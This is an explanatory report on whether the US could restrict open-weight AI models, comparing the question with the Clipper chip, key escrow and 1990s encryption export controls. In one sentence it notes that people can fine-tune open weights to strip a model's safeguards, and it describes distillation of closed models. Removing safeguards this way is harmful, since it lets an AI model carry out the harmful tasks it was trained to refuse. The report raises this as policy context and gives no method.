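# Whether open-weight AI models can be restricted, and what the Clipper chip and encryption export controls suggest

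## What an open-weight model is and where a restriction could apply

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose developer has published its trained parameters, so anyone can download, change and run it. The best-known AI systems, including OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, are closed, meaning the developer keeps the parameters and users can reach the model only through a service. Chinese companies publish most of the strongest open-weight models, which are months behind the best closed ones. During 2026, the US government has been considering restrictions on these open-weight models. All sides in that dispute cite the 1990s, when the government tried to control strong encryption with a chip it had designed and with export licences.

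In June 2026, the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to keep non-Americans from using its two most powerful models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Dawn reported that screening every user was so complicated that the company took both models offline. A single order to one company could end access because Anthropic had not published the weights. If it had published them a month earlier, every downloaded copy would have kept running despite the order.

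### Weights, fine-tuning and distillation

A language model is a very large mathematical function. It takes in text encoded as numbers, multiplies and adds them through many layers, and outputs a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The weights, or parameters, are mostly the numbers it multiplies by. To train the model, a developer runs enormous amounts of text through it and repeatedly adjusts each weight slightly to make the right next token more likely. For an advanced model, this can cost billions of dollars. Training produces a file, and anyone who has it can run the model with free software.

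*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), a survey of who builds and uses open-weight models, counts any model with published weights as open, whatever its licence and however little the developer discloses. Open source in the strict sense requires more than published weights, and The Indian Express notes that open-weight developers often withhold their training data and source code. Among releases above 20 billion parameters, 81% of Chinese models carry the permissive Apache 2.0 or MIT licences, compared with 29% of American ones, according to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*. Amazon released its first open-weight model, Ergo, on December 1, 2026, under a licence that restricts resale by companies with more than $20 million in annual revenue, according to ABC Money's *Amazon launches Ergo, a 1.1 trillion-parameter open AI model* (2026). Such terms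 bind firms that can be sued, but the model runs just as well for someone who ignores them.

Having the weights also lets a user fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a small amount of new data. Fine-tuning costs far less than the original training and can change the model's behaviour substantially. A hospital might fine-tune a model on clinical notes, while someone else might fine-tune the same model to remove its safeguards, meaning the training or filters that make it refuse harmful tasks. The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse and close an account, but can do neither with a local model, which is an open-weight model running on hardware the user controls.

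Distillation doesn't require access to a model's weights. A developer puts many questions to a strong model, collects the answers, and trains another model to imitate them. Open models can therefore gain abilities from closed ones. In July 2026 the White House alleged that the Chinese company Moonshot AI had built its Kimi K3 model by distilling Anthropic's closed Fable 5, The Indian Express reported. Kimi K3's weights are now public.

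### What it takes to run a model locally

A computer has to hold the weights in fast memory while the model runs, and the amount is easy to estimate:

memory in bytes ≈ number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Developers often publish weights at 16 bits each. Users can round them to 4 bits, which cuts the memory they take up to a quarter but loses some quality. A model with 30 billion parameters then needs 30 billion × 4 ÷ 8 = 15 billion bytes, or 15 gigabytes (GB).

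| Parameters | Memory at 4 bits | Hardware that holds it | Who can run it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 billion | 15 GB | One consumer graphics card with 24 GB | A hobbyist with a gaming computer |
| 750 billion | 375 GB | A server with eight 80 GB data-centre chips, or (slowly) a desktop machine with 512 GB | A company, a university laboratory, a determined and well-off individual |
| 3 trillion | 1,500 GB (1.5 terabytes) | A new eight-chip server with about 2,300 GB, or three older servers | A large firm, a cloud company or a government; most others must rent |

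These are minimums, since the model also needs working memory for the text it is handling.

Real models exist at all three sizes. Meta's Muse-Glimmer-30B belongs in the top row. *Alibaba's open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google to claim top spot*, an August article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that the largest Chinese open release of each month in 2026 has ranged from 754 billion to 2.78 trillion parameters. The largest of these, Kimi K3, would need about 1.4 terabytes of memory. Ergo, with 1.1 trillion parameters, would need 550 GB. It uses only 55 billion parameters for any one token, a common design that saves a lot of computation but little memory, because the next token may use different weights.

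So "local" hardware ranges from a gaming computer to a rack of servers, and a ban on local use would mean very different things depending on which it covered. Keeping a model is also much cheaper than running it. A pocket-sized drive can store 1.5 terabytes, so a person could keep a copy of the largest model for years and rent the machines to run it for an afternoon.

Lambert and Brand find that models under 10 billion parameters account for about three quarters of the downloads they track. Stored at 4 bits per parameter, a model of that size takes up less than 5 GB, which an ordinary laptop can handle. The debate over dangerous abilities is mostly about models a hundred times larger.

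### Who publishes open weights, and who uses them

Alibaba's Qwen is the most widely downloaded family of open-weight models. The other leading Chinese developers are DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (Kimi), Zhipu AI, also called Z.ai (GLM), and MiniMax. In the United States, Meta, Google, Nvidia and OpenAI have published weights, and Amazon and the start-ups Thinking Machines and Reflection have done so more recently. Mistral, a French company, also publishes weights.

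In August, Rai (2026) reported in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* that Alibaba's models had passed 3 billion downloads in six months, compared with 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta in 2026. That is hard to reconcile with Lambert and Brand's count of 942 million downloads for Alibaba's Qwen models from late 2023 to March 2026. Growth may explain part of the gap, and Lambert and Brand also count more narrowly, tracking about 1,500 mainline language models. By their count, Chinese models had reached 1.15 billion downloads by March, compared with 723 million for American models and 163 million for European ones.

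Hugging Face is the main site for sharing models, and its *Models Download Stats* explains that the site counts every request for certain files, so none of these numbers is a count of people. An automated test that fetches the same model each night adds 365 downloads a year, while a bank that copies a model once and serves it to 50,000 employees adds one.

Token counts come closer to measuring actual use, but the results vary by source. On OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models, Chinese laboratories' models handled 73% of tokens in the week to December 3, 2026 and American ones 19%, according to UA.News' *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia to expand model lineup*, which relays figures from CNBC. But OpenRouter's customers are developers comparing models. The same article cites an analysis by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, in which American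 models had 81% of the app download market in the third quarter of 2026. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* cites a report by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, which found that open models had 20% of usage by tokens but only 4% of revenue. Open-weight models therefore look like a sizeable minority of all AI use, and Chinese companies supply most of them, which limits what any American rule about American releases could do.

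### Where a government could act

A government could step in at six points, from a model's training to its use. In order, they are the compute for training, the decision to release, the download sites, the companies that run models for others, the buyers, and private possession and use.

Compute, the processing power used to make a model, comes from physical chips made by a few companies. The chips use a great deal of electricity and sit in large buildings. An enforcer would need to know who owns chips in bulk and what they are doing with them, which is harder to find out. About half of the leading models on Hugging Face come with no information on the hardware used to train them, according to *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers, adds to the difficulty because it may reduce the compute needed.

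To stop a release, a government needs legal power over the developer and some test of which models are too dangerous to publish. It would have few developers to watch, since Lambert and Brand's list has 24 organisations, but 13 of them are Chinese and only nine are American. The release is the last point at which a single refusal can keep the file from everyone outside the developer, unless someone steals it.

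Once a model's weights have been published, the obvious next place to apply a restriction is the site where people download them. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) describes Hugging Face as the main global platform for open weights since 2019, so an order to that one company would reach a large share of downloads. The enforcer would have to recognise renamed, compressed and fine-tuned copies among more than 3 million public models. Qwen alone had 151,448 derivatives on the site by the summer of 2026, according to Hugging Face figures quoted by Constellation Research. The order would not affect other sites, such as ModelScope in China, or copies that people already have.

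Many users never download an open model but pay a company such as Amazon, Microsoft, Together AI or Fireworks to run it for them. For the largest models, most users have little choice. These companies have addresses, contracts and billing records, so a government could give them a list of barred models or require them to identify their customers. It would need inspectors who can tell what is running on a given server. These rules would miss anyone who has enough hardware of their own or an account with a company in another country.

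A restriction could also apply to buyers. A government can refuse to buy products built on certain models, forbid regulated industries to use them, or make firms disclose which models they use. ABC Money reports that Amazon's cloud customers already worry about rules that would block Chinese models or require such disclosure. Enforcing these rules would take audits and a way to trace a product back to its underlying model. Firms with lawyers would mostly comply, but a criminal group would have no reason to.

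The last point where a restriction could apply is private possession and use. A model that runs on a disconnected computer sends no traffic to intercept, and its file looks like any other large file until someone opens it. Police would need a law that makes the copy itself illegal, grounds to search a home or an office, and the skill to identify what they find. They would also have to work without knowing how many people hold a copy, since download counts do not measure that.

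### Three questions to keep apart

Each of these measures raises three questions: whether a government could enforce it, whether it would reduce harm, and whether its benefits would outweigh its drawbacks. People often answer one and assume the others are settled.

If the United States barred American cloud companies from running Kimi K3, it could probably enforce the ban quite well. Whether the ban reduced harm would depend on how dangerous users responded, since they might rent servers abroad or switch to another model. The relevant measure is marginal risk, the harm that open weights make possible beyond what other available tools already allow. Export officials have long considered a related question, foreign availability, which is whether people can get the controlled item from another country.

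A rule that thousands of people evade may still reduce harm if it stops careless users or delays skilled ones until defenders have fixed the weaknesses they would exploit. But a rule that reduces harm may have drawbacks too large to justify it, and some of those would fall on researchers. In the latest round of the three main machine-learning conferences, papers that used only open-weight models outnumbered those that used only closed models by three to one, according to 凤凰网 (ifeng.com).

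### Export controls and encryption keys

An export control requires a government licence before goods, software or technical knowledge go to foreign places or persons. The exporter applies, and officials consider what the item is, who will receive it and how it will be used before they grant the licence, refuse it or attach conditions. American limits on selling advanced chips to China work this way. Because the sender must comply, export controls suit shipments of chips better than files on a public website, where the sender doesn't know who will download them. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory*, an essay against restricting American open releases, accepts that export controls can delay a rival and raise its costs, but argues that they can no longer determine who leads in AI.

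An encryption key is a secret number. Encryption uses it to scramble a message so that only someone with the right key can turn it back into readable text, even if the scrambling procedure is public. An eavesdropper without the key can try every possible one, but each bit added to the key's length doubles the work. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and a 56-bit key has about 72 quadrillion, or 65,536 times as many. A government that wants to read other people's messages can therefore try to limit keys to lengths its own computers can search, or it can have third parties store copies of the keys and hand them over under legal authority, which is called key escrow. The United States tried both in the 1990s.

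## How the Clipper chip worked and why it failed

The American attempt at key escrow began with the TSD-3600, a telephone accessory that AT&T announced in 1992. It sat between a telephone and its handset and scrambled calls to anyone who had the same device. AT&T aimed it at business executives and priced it at $1,295, according to Gizmodo's *The Short Life and Humiliating Death of the Clipper Chip* (2023). It used the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher the government had published in the 1970s, with a 56-bit key. Matt Blaze, who was then starting out as a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, recalls in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011) that this encryption made eavesdropping practically impossible with the technology of the time, for the police as well as for criminals.

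The FBI wanted the product changed before it spread. In February 1993 its director, William Sessions, sent the National Security Council a secret briefing, which the government later released with many passages blacked out. In *Clipper Encryption*, Sessions (1993) wrote that the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, had designed a different chip for the device at the Justice Department's request. The government would buy 9,000 of the modified devices at about $1,000 each, probably with money from the department's asset forfeiture fund. AT&T agreed to the change and recalled the DES models.

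### The government's case

President Bill Clinton's administration announced the Clipper chip on April 16, 1993. It argued that companies and citizens needed encryption to protect their secrets, but that the same products would let drug dealers and terrorists talk without fear of a wiretap. The chip would give the public a stronger cipher than most on sale, and police with a court order could still listen. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (1993) stressed that the chip gave police no new authority to intercept communications. Stewart Baker, the NSA's general counsel at the time, remembers Vice President Al Gore's relief at a proposal that seemed to need no painful compromise. Baker was one of 11 people interviewed for *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, Jarvis and Martin's study of why the policy failed.

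The programme was voluntary. The presidential directive in the White House's *Public Encryption Management* (1993) told the attorney general to "request" that manufacturers install the chip and not to hide from the public that police would have access. The White House was not proposing to ban other encryption, but it left open whether it would do so if the plan failed. It also would not say that Americans had a right to "an unbreakable commercial encryption product". Jarvis and Martin found that the FBI had already gone further in private, calling in a classified 1992 report for a ban on encryption that police could not decrypt in real time.

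### How agents would have read a call

The chip encrypted calls with Skipjack, a cipher the NSA had designed in secret. Skipjack's key had 80 bits, 24 more than that of DES, so an attacker would have to try 2^24 (about 16.8 million) times as many keys. The government asked a panel of outside experts to examine the cipher. According to *Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015), the panel estimated that the cost of trying every Skipjack key would take 36 years to fall to the 1993 cost of trying every DES key. That fits computing costs halving every 18 months, since offsetting 24 extra bits takes 24 halvings, or 36 years.

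Only the government, its contractors and that panel could see how Skipjack worked. If the NSA had published it, anyone could have written a program that used the cipher and left out the escrow. To stay secret, Skipjack had to be confined to tamper-resistant chips, which one company, Mykotronx, programmed in California.

Three keys were involved in each call:

- The session key scrambled the conversation. The two devices agreed on a new one for every call.
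- The unit key was different for every chip, and Mykotronx fixed it in the chip before sale.
- The family key was the same in all Clipper chips that could talk to one another.

The government would keep a copy of each unit key, split into two parts, with one at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the other at the Treasury Department. The parts were combined using exclusive-or, which writes a 1 where two strings of bits differ and a 0 where they match. If one part is 0110 and the other is 1101, the key is 1011. Someone who has only 0110 learns nothing about the key, because all sixteen four-bit keys are still possible.

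At the start of each call, the chip sent a three-part, 128-bit package called the Law Enforcement Access Field, or LEAF. The chip encrypted the whole package with the family key.

| Part of the LEAF | Length | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Serial number of the sending chip | 32 bits | Identified the unit key that agents would need |
| Session key, encrypted with the unit key | 80 bits | Gave agents the key to the call once they had the unit key |
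| Checksum | 16 bits | Let the receiving chip test whether the LEAF was valid |

An agency that wanted to listen would go through these steps:

1. Get a court order for the wiretap, then record the scrambled call and its LEAF.
2. Decrypt the LEAF with the family key, which reveals the serial number and the session key, still encrypted.
3. Take the serial number and the court order to both custodians and collect the two halves of the unit key.
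4. Combine the halves into the unit key.
5. Use the unit key to decrypt the session key.
6. Use the session key to decrypt the conversation.

Agents would have to get the unit key from the custodians only once for each device. They could then decrypt later calls as they happened, as the FBI promised in its briefing, for as long as the court order lasted. But the unit key stayed the same for the life of the chip, so it would also decrypt any call the agency had recorded earlier or after the order expired. Only the rules for handling keys would prevent that. The FBI also acknowledged in the briefing that anyone who obtained the list of unit keys could listen to every Clipper phone in use.

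### Blaze's attack on the LEAF

The scheme depended on users sending the LEAF, which did nothing for them. The designers therefore built the chips so that the receiving one would not decrypt a call until it had a valid LEAF. The receiving chip had no copy of the sender's unit key, so it could check only the LEAF's 16-bit checksum, not whether the encrypted session key inside was the real one.

The NSA gave Blaze prototype cards that plugged into a computer and contained a newer chip with the same escrow system. Blaze (1994), in *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard*, described what he did with them. A 16-bit checksum has 2^16, or 65,536, possible values, so a string of 128 random bits has a 1 in 65,536 chance of passing as a valid LEAF. A user can make up random strings and test them on their own card until one passes, then send that one. Each test took Blaze's equipment 38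 milliseconds, so the average search would take:

65,536 tries × 0.038 seconds ≈ 2,490 seconds ≈ 42 minutes

The receiving chip would accept the fake LEAF, and both sides would have the full strength of Skipjack encryption. Agents who decrypted the LEAF would find a correct checksum but a meaningless serial number and a useless session key. Blaze credited Ken Shirriff, who had posted to an internet newsgroup that January, as apparently the first to notice that the checksum might be vulnerable to this kind of search.

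Blaze accepted that the 42-minute search probably made the method impractical for live telephone calls, Clipper's main purpose. The caller could not do the search beforehand because the devices chose the session key only when the call began. The method was better suited to e-mail, faxes and stored files, where delays matter less. Sixty cards working together would cut the search to under 45 seconds, and Blaze expected that someone could package the method as a software patch that needed no skill to install. He also showed that two cooperating users could avoid sending the LEAF altogether. The receiver's chip would generate and load its own LEAF, so the sender never had to transmit one.

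These methods shut out the government and left users slightly safer than before, without breaking Skipjack or helping an eavesdropper. The government could have fixed the checksum by making it longer. At 32 bits, the same search on one card would have taken about five years, although Blaze warned that a larger LEAF would mean re-engineering many chips and products. The methods that relied on users cooperating with each other would have been harder to stop.

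The finding made the front page of The New York Times. NIST (1994) replied that the system still met its basic design objective of giving users very secure communications while letting police carry out lawful wiretaps. That was a fair answer for telephones but a weaker one for computers, where the government planned to extend escrow next.

### Who bought it and who objected

Very few people bought a Clipper phone. Blaze recalls that AT&T was the only company that made a full product with the chip. According to *Inside AT&T TSD-3600E Telephone Security Device (Clipper Chip)*, the government was the device's only major customer, and most of the units it bought sat unopened in storage for more than ten years. If the government bought all 9,000 units in the FBI's plan, it would have spent about $9 million.

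The chip added little to the price of AT&T's device. Mykotronx charged $26 for a programmed chip, according to Crypto Museum's *Clipper Chip*, and AT&T had told the FBI that the device would cost the government about $1,000 with either DES or Clipper. So the price explains why few people bought secure telephones of any kind, but not why they would avoid this one.

Opinion was against the chip from early on. On the day of the announcement, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, praised the process but questioned the need for a secret standard (EFF, 1993). Weeks later, 26 large computer companies, including Apple, IBM and AT&T itself, criticised the plan's economics through their trade association. Kehl and colleagues report that when NIST asked for public comments that summer, only two of the 320 it received were favourable. An electronic petition gathered more than 50,000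 signatures, a very large number for 1994.

The administration went ahead anyway. The White House's *Statement of the Press Secretary* (1994), issued on February 4, announced steps to carry out its review of encryption policy, and that month the government adopted Clipper's technology as a standard for federal agencies. A month later, Time (1994) published a poll of 1,000 Americans in which 80% opposed the chip and two-thirds considered the privacy of phone calls more important than police wiretaps. Respondents had just been told what the chip was, so the 80% reflects first reactions more than settled views.

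### Key escrow without the chip

The government kept pursuing key escrow after the Clipper chip lost momentum. In 1994 Gore wrote to Representative Maria Cantwell, a critic of the government's encryption policy, and some people read the letter as a retreat. *Cyphernomicon*, an activist's collection of questions and answers, treated it instead as a probable turn towards "software key escrow", and the policy did move in that direction. Companies would build escrow into their own programs, with ciphers of their choice and keys of up to 64 bits. Private agents certified by the government would hold copies of the keys. In return, the government would loosen its export rules, which otherwise barred most products with keys longer than 40 bits.

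By July 1996 the administration was calling its plan "key recovery". Trusted private companies would hold the keys, and customers could recover lost keys from them. Bruce McConnell, who co-chaired the administration's committee on encryption, told Jarvis and Martin that officials marketed this as something everybody would want. The argument made sense for stored files, since a company that loses a key can lose years of records with it, but callers have very little use for a spare key to their telephone calls.

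That October, Gore offered to let companies export products with 56-bit keys for two years if they promised to develop key recovery. They would have to renew their licences every six months and show progress each time. Eleven companies, including Apple and IBM, formed a Key Recovery Alliance, which grew to more than fifty. It's doubtful how many were sincere. Jim Bidzos, who ran the encryption company RSA Data Security, belonged to the alliance but wrote in The New York Times in 1997 that key recovery was like handing the government the keys to people's whole lives. He later said that some members just didn't want to refuse the government outright.

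An expert review requested by Congress also went against the policy. The National Research Council, which advises the government on science, published *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* in 1996. The report treated escrow as one of several ways to give officials access to encrypted information. Its main recommendation was that no law should bar any form of encryption within the United States. Tech Monitor reported that the committee opposed promoting escrow aggressively right away but thought some pilot projects worthwhile.

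In May 1997, about a dozen cryptographers and security researchers, including Blaze, published *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption*. They put civil liberties aside and asked whether a system that met the police's requirements could work on a large scale. They concluded that key recovery would always be less secure, more expensive and harder to use than the same encryption without it, and that the infrastructure it needed would be enormously complex and beyond what anyone in the field knew how to build securely. This objection was much broader than Blaze's in 1994, because a longer checksum would not answer it. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an industry-funded group, had convened the experts. Jim Dempsey, one of its officials, told Jarvis and Martin that after the report the government could no longer ask people to take its technical judgement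 on trust.

The plan also needed support from foreign governments, because an American company could hardly sell escrowed products in countries that rejected escrow. In 1997 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), then a group of 29 mostly rich countries, declined to endorse it. France had backed the American position, while Canada, Australia, Denmark and Finland had opposed it. That October the European Commission explicitly rejected key escrow and warned that people who feared monitoring might stay offline. Jarvis and Martin date the end of the policy to around this time, while Blaze dates it to the end of the decade, when the government relaxed the export rules that had been its main means of pressure.

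### Competing explanations

The Clipper chip had failed commercially by the mid-1990s, but the policy of key escrow lasted until at least late 1997. People who disagree about why Clipper failed are often explaining different events, and the reasons for one may not apply to the other.

Blaze's discovery is the most popular explanation for Clipper's failure. Kehl and colleagues call it the final death blow to the chip, and Foley (2019), in *Regulating Contested Reality*, gives it a similar role. Blaze himself wrote on his website, while George W. Bush was president, that technical vulnerabilities, not worries about privacy, had ended Clipper. By 2011 he thought his paper might have hastened the end but that escrow would probably have failed anyway. His later view fits the evidence better. The attack was impractical on the only Clipper product that reached the market, which was already selling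 badly, and the government kept pursuing escrow for three more years. None of Jarvis and Martin's interviewees named the flaw as the deciding factor. The flaw probably did the most harm to the government's reputation for competence, which mattered because the cipher was secret and buyers had to take its strength on trust.

The chip failed commercially because almost nobody had a reason to choose it. MIT OpenCourseWare (2005) notes that Clipper phones would not interoperate with other phones, so buyers could have secure conversations only with each other. Senator Patrick Leahy pointed out at a 1994 hearing that criminals who knew the government held the keys would use something else. A law-abiding company might not mind police access, but it gained nothing from allowing it and took on the risk that someone would steal or misuse the keys. Government purchases were supposed to create a market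 large enough to overcome these drawbacks, but a few thousand telephones were not enough. Because the government never made escrow compulsory, the episode is poor evidence about how well a mandate would have worked.

Rival products without escrow made Clipper easier to reject. The best known was PGP, a free encryption program, but Jarvis and Martin's interviewees mostly dismissed its influence because it was so hard to use. McConnell called it "background noise" in policy discussions. Ordinary commercial software mattered more. Blaze explains that by the early 1990s a general-purpose computer could encrypt data about as well as a special chip, at almost no extra cost. Because the Skipjack algorithm was secret, Clipper had to run in hardware just as encryption was moving into software. This helps explain why the government switched from a chip to software escrow, but not why software escrow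 also failed.

Opposition on civil-liberties grounds was widespread and vocal. Richard George, a former technical director at the NSA, thinks it was central, along with court rulings against the export rules. He told Jarvis and Martin that the administration came to believe the policy could not work when so much of the country opposed it. The timing weakens his account, since the administration adopted the standard after the hostile comments of 1993 and kept pursuing the policy for years after the poll of 1994. McConnell recalls that officials heard the privacy arguments but found the economic ones easier to absorb. Baker thought privacy groups could not have won alone but were formidable with Silicon Valley's support.

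Jarvis and Martin conclude that industry decided the matter. Foley notes that some companies were at first willing to make or sell Clipper products because they expected escrow to make exporting easier. But Microsoft, RSA Data Security and their trade associations argued that foreigners would not buy products whose keys the American government could obtain, and that overseas competitors would take the business. McConnell called industry "the strongest voice and the biggest factor". William Reinsch, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department, said everyone understood that escrow could not work unless companies wanted it to. Dorothy Denning, the computer scientist who led the review of Skipjack and was Clipper's best-known academic defender, also thought industry may have played the largest part. Among those interviewed, only George denied that industry had much influence.

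Jarvis and Martin interviewed only 11 of the 55 people they asked, none of whom had led the FBI. The interviewees were recalling events from a quarter of a century earlier, and some had reputations to protect. Their accounts are better evidence of what persuaded officials than of whether industry was right. Baker says that nobody looked closely at industry's claim about foreign buyers. He suggests that each country could have held the keys for products sold there, so that a Turkish customer would have answered to Turkish courts, but no one tried this. Industry's claim was still plausible, since it's hard to see why a German bank would buy a telephone whose keys the US Treasury held, and the European Commission's rejection in 1997 made it stronger.

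On this evidence, the chip failed because it offered buyers nothing they wanted, and the wider policy failed because companies refused to build escrow and other governments refused to accept it. The explanation based on industry's refusal is strongest for 1996 and 1997, when the government had little left to offer except export licences. A longer checksum would probably not have saved the chip or the policy. Agreement at the OECD might have prolonged the policy by weakening the argument about foreign markets, but the security problems in the experts' report would have remained.

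### Whether police lost their wiretaps

The government had predicted that without escrow, encryption would defeat its wiretaps. For a long time, official figures did not support this prediction. Investigators encountered encryption in six of the 3,194 legal wiretaps in 2010, and it did not keep them from the evidence in any of the six, according to the federal count that Blaze cites. He explains that encrypted messages usually also exist unencrypted on a computer at one end of the conversation, where investigators can get them by other means. Denning told Jarvis and Martin that even in the 1990s the FBI was not having much trouble with encryption.

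These figures leave out intelligence work, and they may miss cases where investigators never applied for a wiretap because they expected it to be useless. They also predate end-to-end encryption on the most popular messaging services. In early 2021 Baker told Jarvis and Martin that the NSA had been right about criminals and terrorists, and that people were only beginning to feel the effects of unbreakable encryption.

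## What the encryption export controls of the 1990s did and did not stop

The export controls on encryption are better evidence than the Clipper chip of what a binding restriction on software can do. Nobody had to buy a Clipper phone, but every American company that sold software abroad had to obey the controls, and breaking them could be a crime. The controls covered almost all encryption at the start of the Cold War and very little of it after January 2000.

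### Encryption on the munitions list

According to the National Research Council, cryptography in the United States was largely the business of the NSA until the 1970s, and the most advanced kinds went mainly to soldiers, diplomats and spies. After the Second World War the government put all encryption on its list of munitions, and exporters needed a licence from the State Department. *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2005) recounts how the NSA later tried to gain legal control over research as well. By then the government had published the Data Encryption Standard, and academics had invented public-key cryptography, which lets two people who have never met agree on a secret key over an open line. The NSA still had the export rules, but for research it got only a voluntary arrangement in which researchers could send it their papers for comment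 before publishing.

A munitions licence named the product and the customer, but a company that sold through distributors often didn't know who its final customers were. Approval could take weeks or months. The Commerce Department, which licensed goods with both civilian and military uses, had less strict rules. It had to decide within 120 days and consider whether foreign companies sold an equivalent product, and exporters could challenge its decisions before a judge. The State Department, which issued munitions licences, had no deadline, and exporters couldn't challenge its decisions in this way. It could refuse a licence for a program even if foreign buyers could get an equivalent one elsewhere.

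After talking to senior officials, the National Research Council concluded that the controls had two purposes. The first was to delay the worldwide spread of strong encryption. Intelligence officials accepted that encryption would eventually keep them from reading much of what they could read at the time, and they wanted to delay that. The second was to let the government see and influence what companies were developing, since anyone who hoped to export a product had to show it to officials first.

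### The 40-bit rule

In 1992 the NSA and the software industry agreed on a faster export route for mass-market programs. To qualify, a program had to use RC2 or RC4, two ciphers owned by RSA Data Security, with a 40-bit key. Before two computers can talk privately, they use public-key cryptography to agree on a secret key, and for this step an exported program could use numbers of at most 512 bits. This second limit turned out to matter much later. An attacker can break this kind of key by factoring a large number, which is far quicker than trying every possibility, so a 512-bit key is weaker than its length suggests. The program also had to stop users from changing either limit. The State Department published these conditions in a newsletter, without asking for public comment.

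In practice, mass-market software could be exported only with keys of up to 40 bits. The National Research Council looked for an analysis behind that limit, found none, and thought it was probably a political compromise. Banks and the foreign offices of American companies could usually get licences for stronger products, often with 56-bit DES. Officials said they approved nearly every application, but companies replied that they didn't apply once the NSA had told them in preliminary talks that they would be refused.

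Outsiders soon showed that 40-bit keys gave little protection. In the summer of 1995 Damien Doligez, of the French research institute INRIA, took a message sent to Netscape's online shop in the browser's "secure" mode and found its key in eight days by trying keys on about 120 workstations and a few parallel computers. In January 1996 an undergraduate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) also found a 40-bit key in eight days, using a single graphics computer that cost $83,000.

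DES lasted a little longer. In June 1997 volunteers who had pooled thousands of computers over the internet found a 56-bit DES key after 96 days. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation found another in 56 hours with a machine it had built for less than $250,000. In January 1999 the same machine, working with a network of volunteers' computers, took 22 hours and 15 minutes.

The student's computer tried about 830,000 keys a second, and the foundation's machine about 90 billion. Dividing the number of possible keys by those speeds gives the time needed to try them all:

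| Key length | Possible keys | Student's computer, 1996 | Purpose-built machine, 1998 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 15 days | 12 seconds |
| 56 bits | 72 quadrillion | 2,750 years | 9 days |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10^38 | 1.3 × 10^25 years | 1.2 × 10^20 years |

An attacker who tries every possible key will, on average, find the right one after trying half of them. Improvements in computers of the kind seen in the 1990s would not have made this method practical against a 128-bit key.

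Weak encryption could still hinder mass surveillance. Diffie and Landau point out that interception equipment has a fraction of a second to decide whether a message is worth recording. If even a few percent of the world's messages had used 40-bit keys, the NSA could have broken any one of them but would have struggled to choose which ones to break. So the 1992 agreement was a real concession by the agency, even though it left users poorly protected.

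### PGP and the printed book

In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released PGP (Pretty Good Privacy), a free program that encrypted e-mail with keys far longer than the export rules allowed. People uploaded it only to sites in the United States, according to Kehl and colleagues, but foreign users also obtained it. The Justice Department investigated Zimmermann for three years over possible export violations. It dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him or explaining why.

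It was unclear whether posting a file online counted as exporting it. The National Research Council found no formal rule, only a 1994 State Department letter that seemed to offer two legal ways to post encryption software. A site could block computers outside the United States and Canada, or it could put the program in a folder whose name changed every few minutes and give the current name in a public notice saying that the software was only for Americans and Canadians. Under the second method, a foreigner could presumably still read the notice and download the program.

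While Zimmermann was under investigation, MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book, in a typeface that computers could easily scan. The government did not try to stop the book. Diffie and Landau suggest that this is why the case ended, though the grand jury never gave its reasons. A prosecutor would have had to persuade a jury that Zimmermann's file was a munition while bookshops sold the same text. In 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned the printed code of a later version and rebuilt the program from it.

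In 1994, an engineer named Phil Karn asked the State Department whether he could export a cryptography textbook and a floppy disk containing the same code. The department allowed the book to be exported but put the disk under strict controls. Karn and others took the question of whether code is speech to court.

PGP shows that the government could not keep a free program away from foreigners who wanted it. But PGP was hard to use, which may have limited how many did.

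### The retreat of 1996 to 2000

In November 1996 President Clinton moved most commercial encryption from the State Department's list to the Commerce Department's. The staff who reviewed applications moved with it, and the Justice Department gained a role, so exporters doubted that much would change.

In September 1998, two months after the Electronic Frontier Foundation's machine had broken DES, the administration stopped requiring companies to promise key recovery in return for permission to export 56-bit products. By then customers wanted 128-bit keys, which cost no more to use. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, the administration would approve products with keys of any length for American companies' foreign subsidiaries, for health and insurance companies, and for online merchants in 45 countries. But many products that private individuals would use to encrypt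 their e-mail remained restricted.

The United States, which had been stricter than most of its allies for years, also tried to get them to adopt similar rules. Koops's *Crypto Law Survey* records that COCOM, the Western allies' export-control group, decided in 1991 to allow exports of mass-market encryption software, while the United States kept separate regulations. In 1998 American negotiators persuaded the 33 members of COCOM's successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, to exempt mass-market encryption from controls only if its keys were 64 bits or shorter. But *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again* (Ruohonen and Kimppa, 2019) explains that each member applies the common list at its own discretion and that no member can veto another's exports. European governments then learned more about Echelon, an American-led interception network that many suspected of commercial spying. In June 2000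 the European Union announced that it would end encryption export controls among its members and their close trading partners.

By then the United States had given up most of its own export controls. The White House announced the change in September 1999, and the new rule came out on January 14, 2000. Companies could sell retail encryption products with keys of any length to almost any private buyer abroad after a single technical review, which officials were meant to finish within 30 days. Anyone who published free encryption source code on the web only had to tell the Commerce Department. In July, after the European decision, the administration also stopped requiring licenses for exports to the European Union and several other allies.

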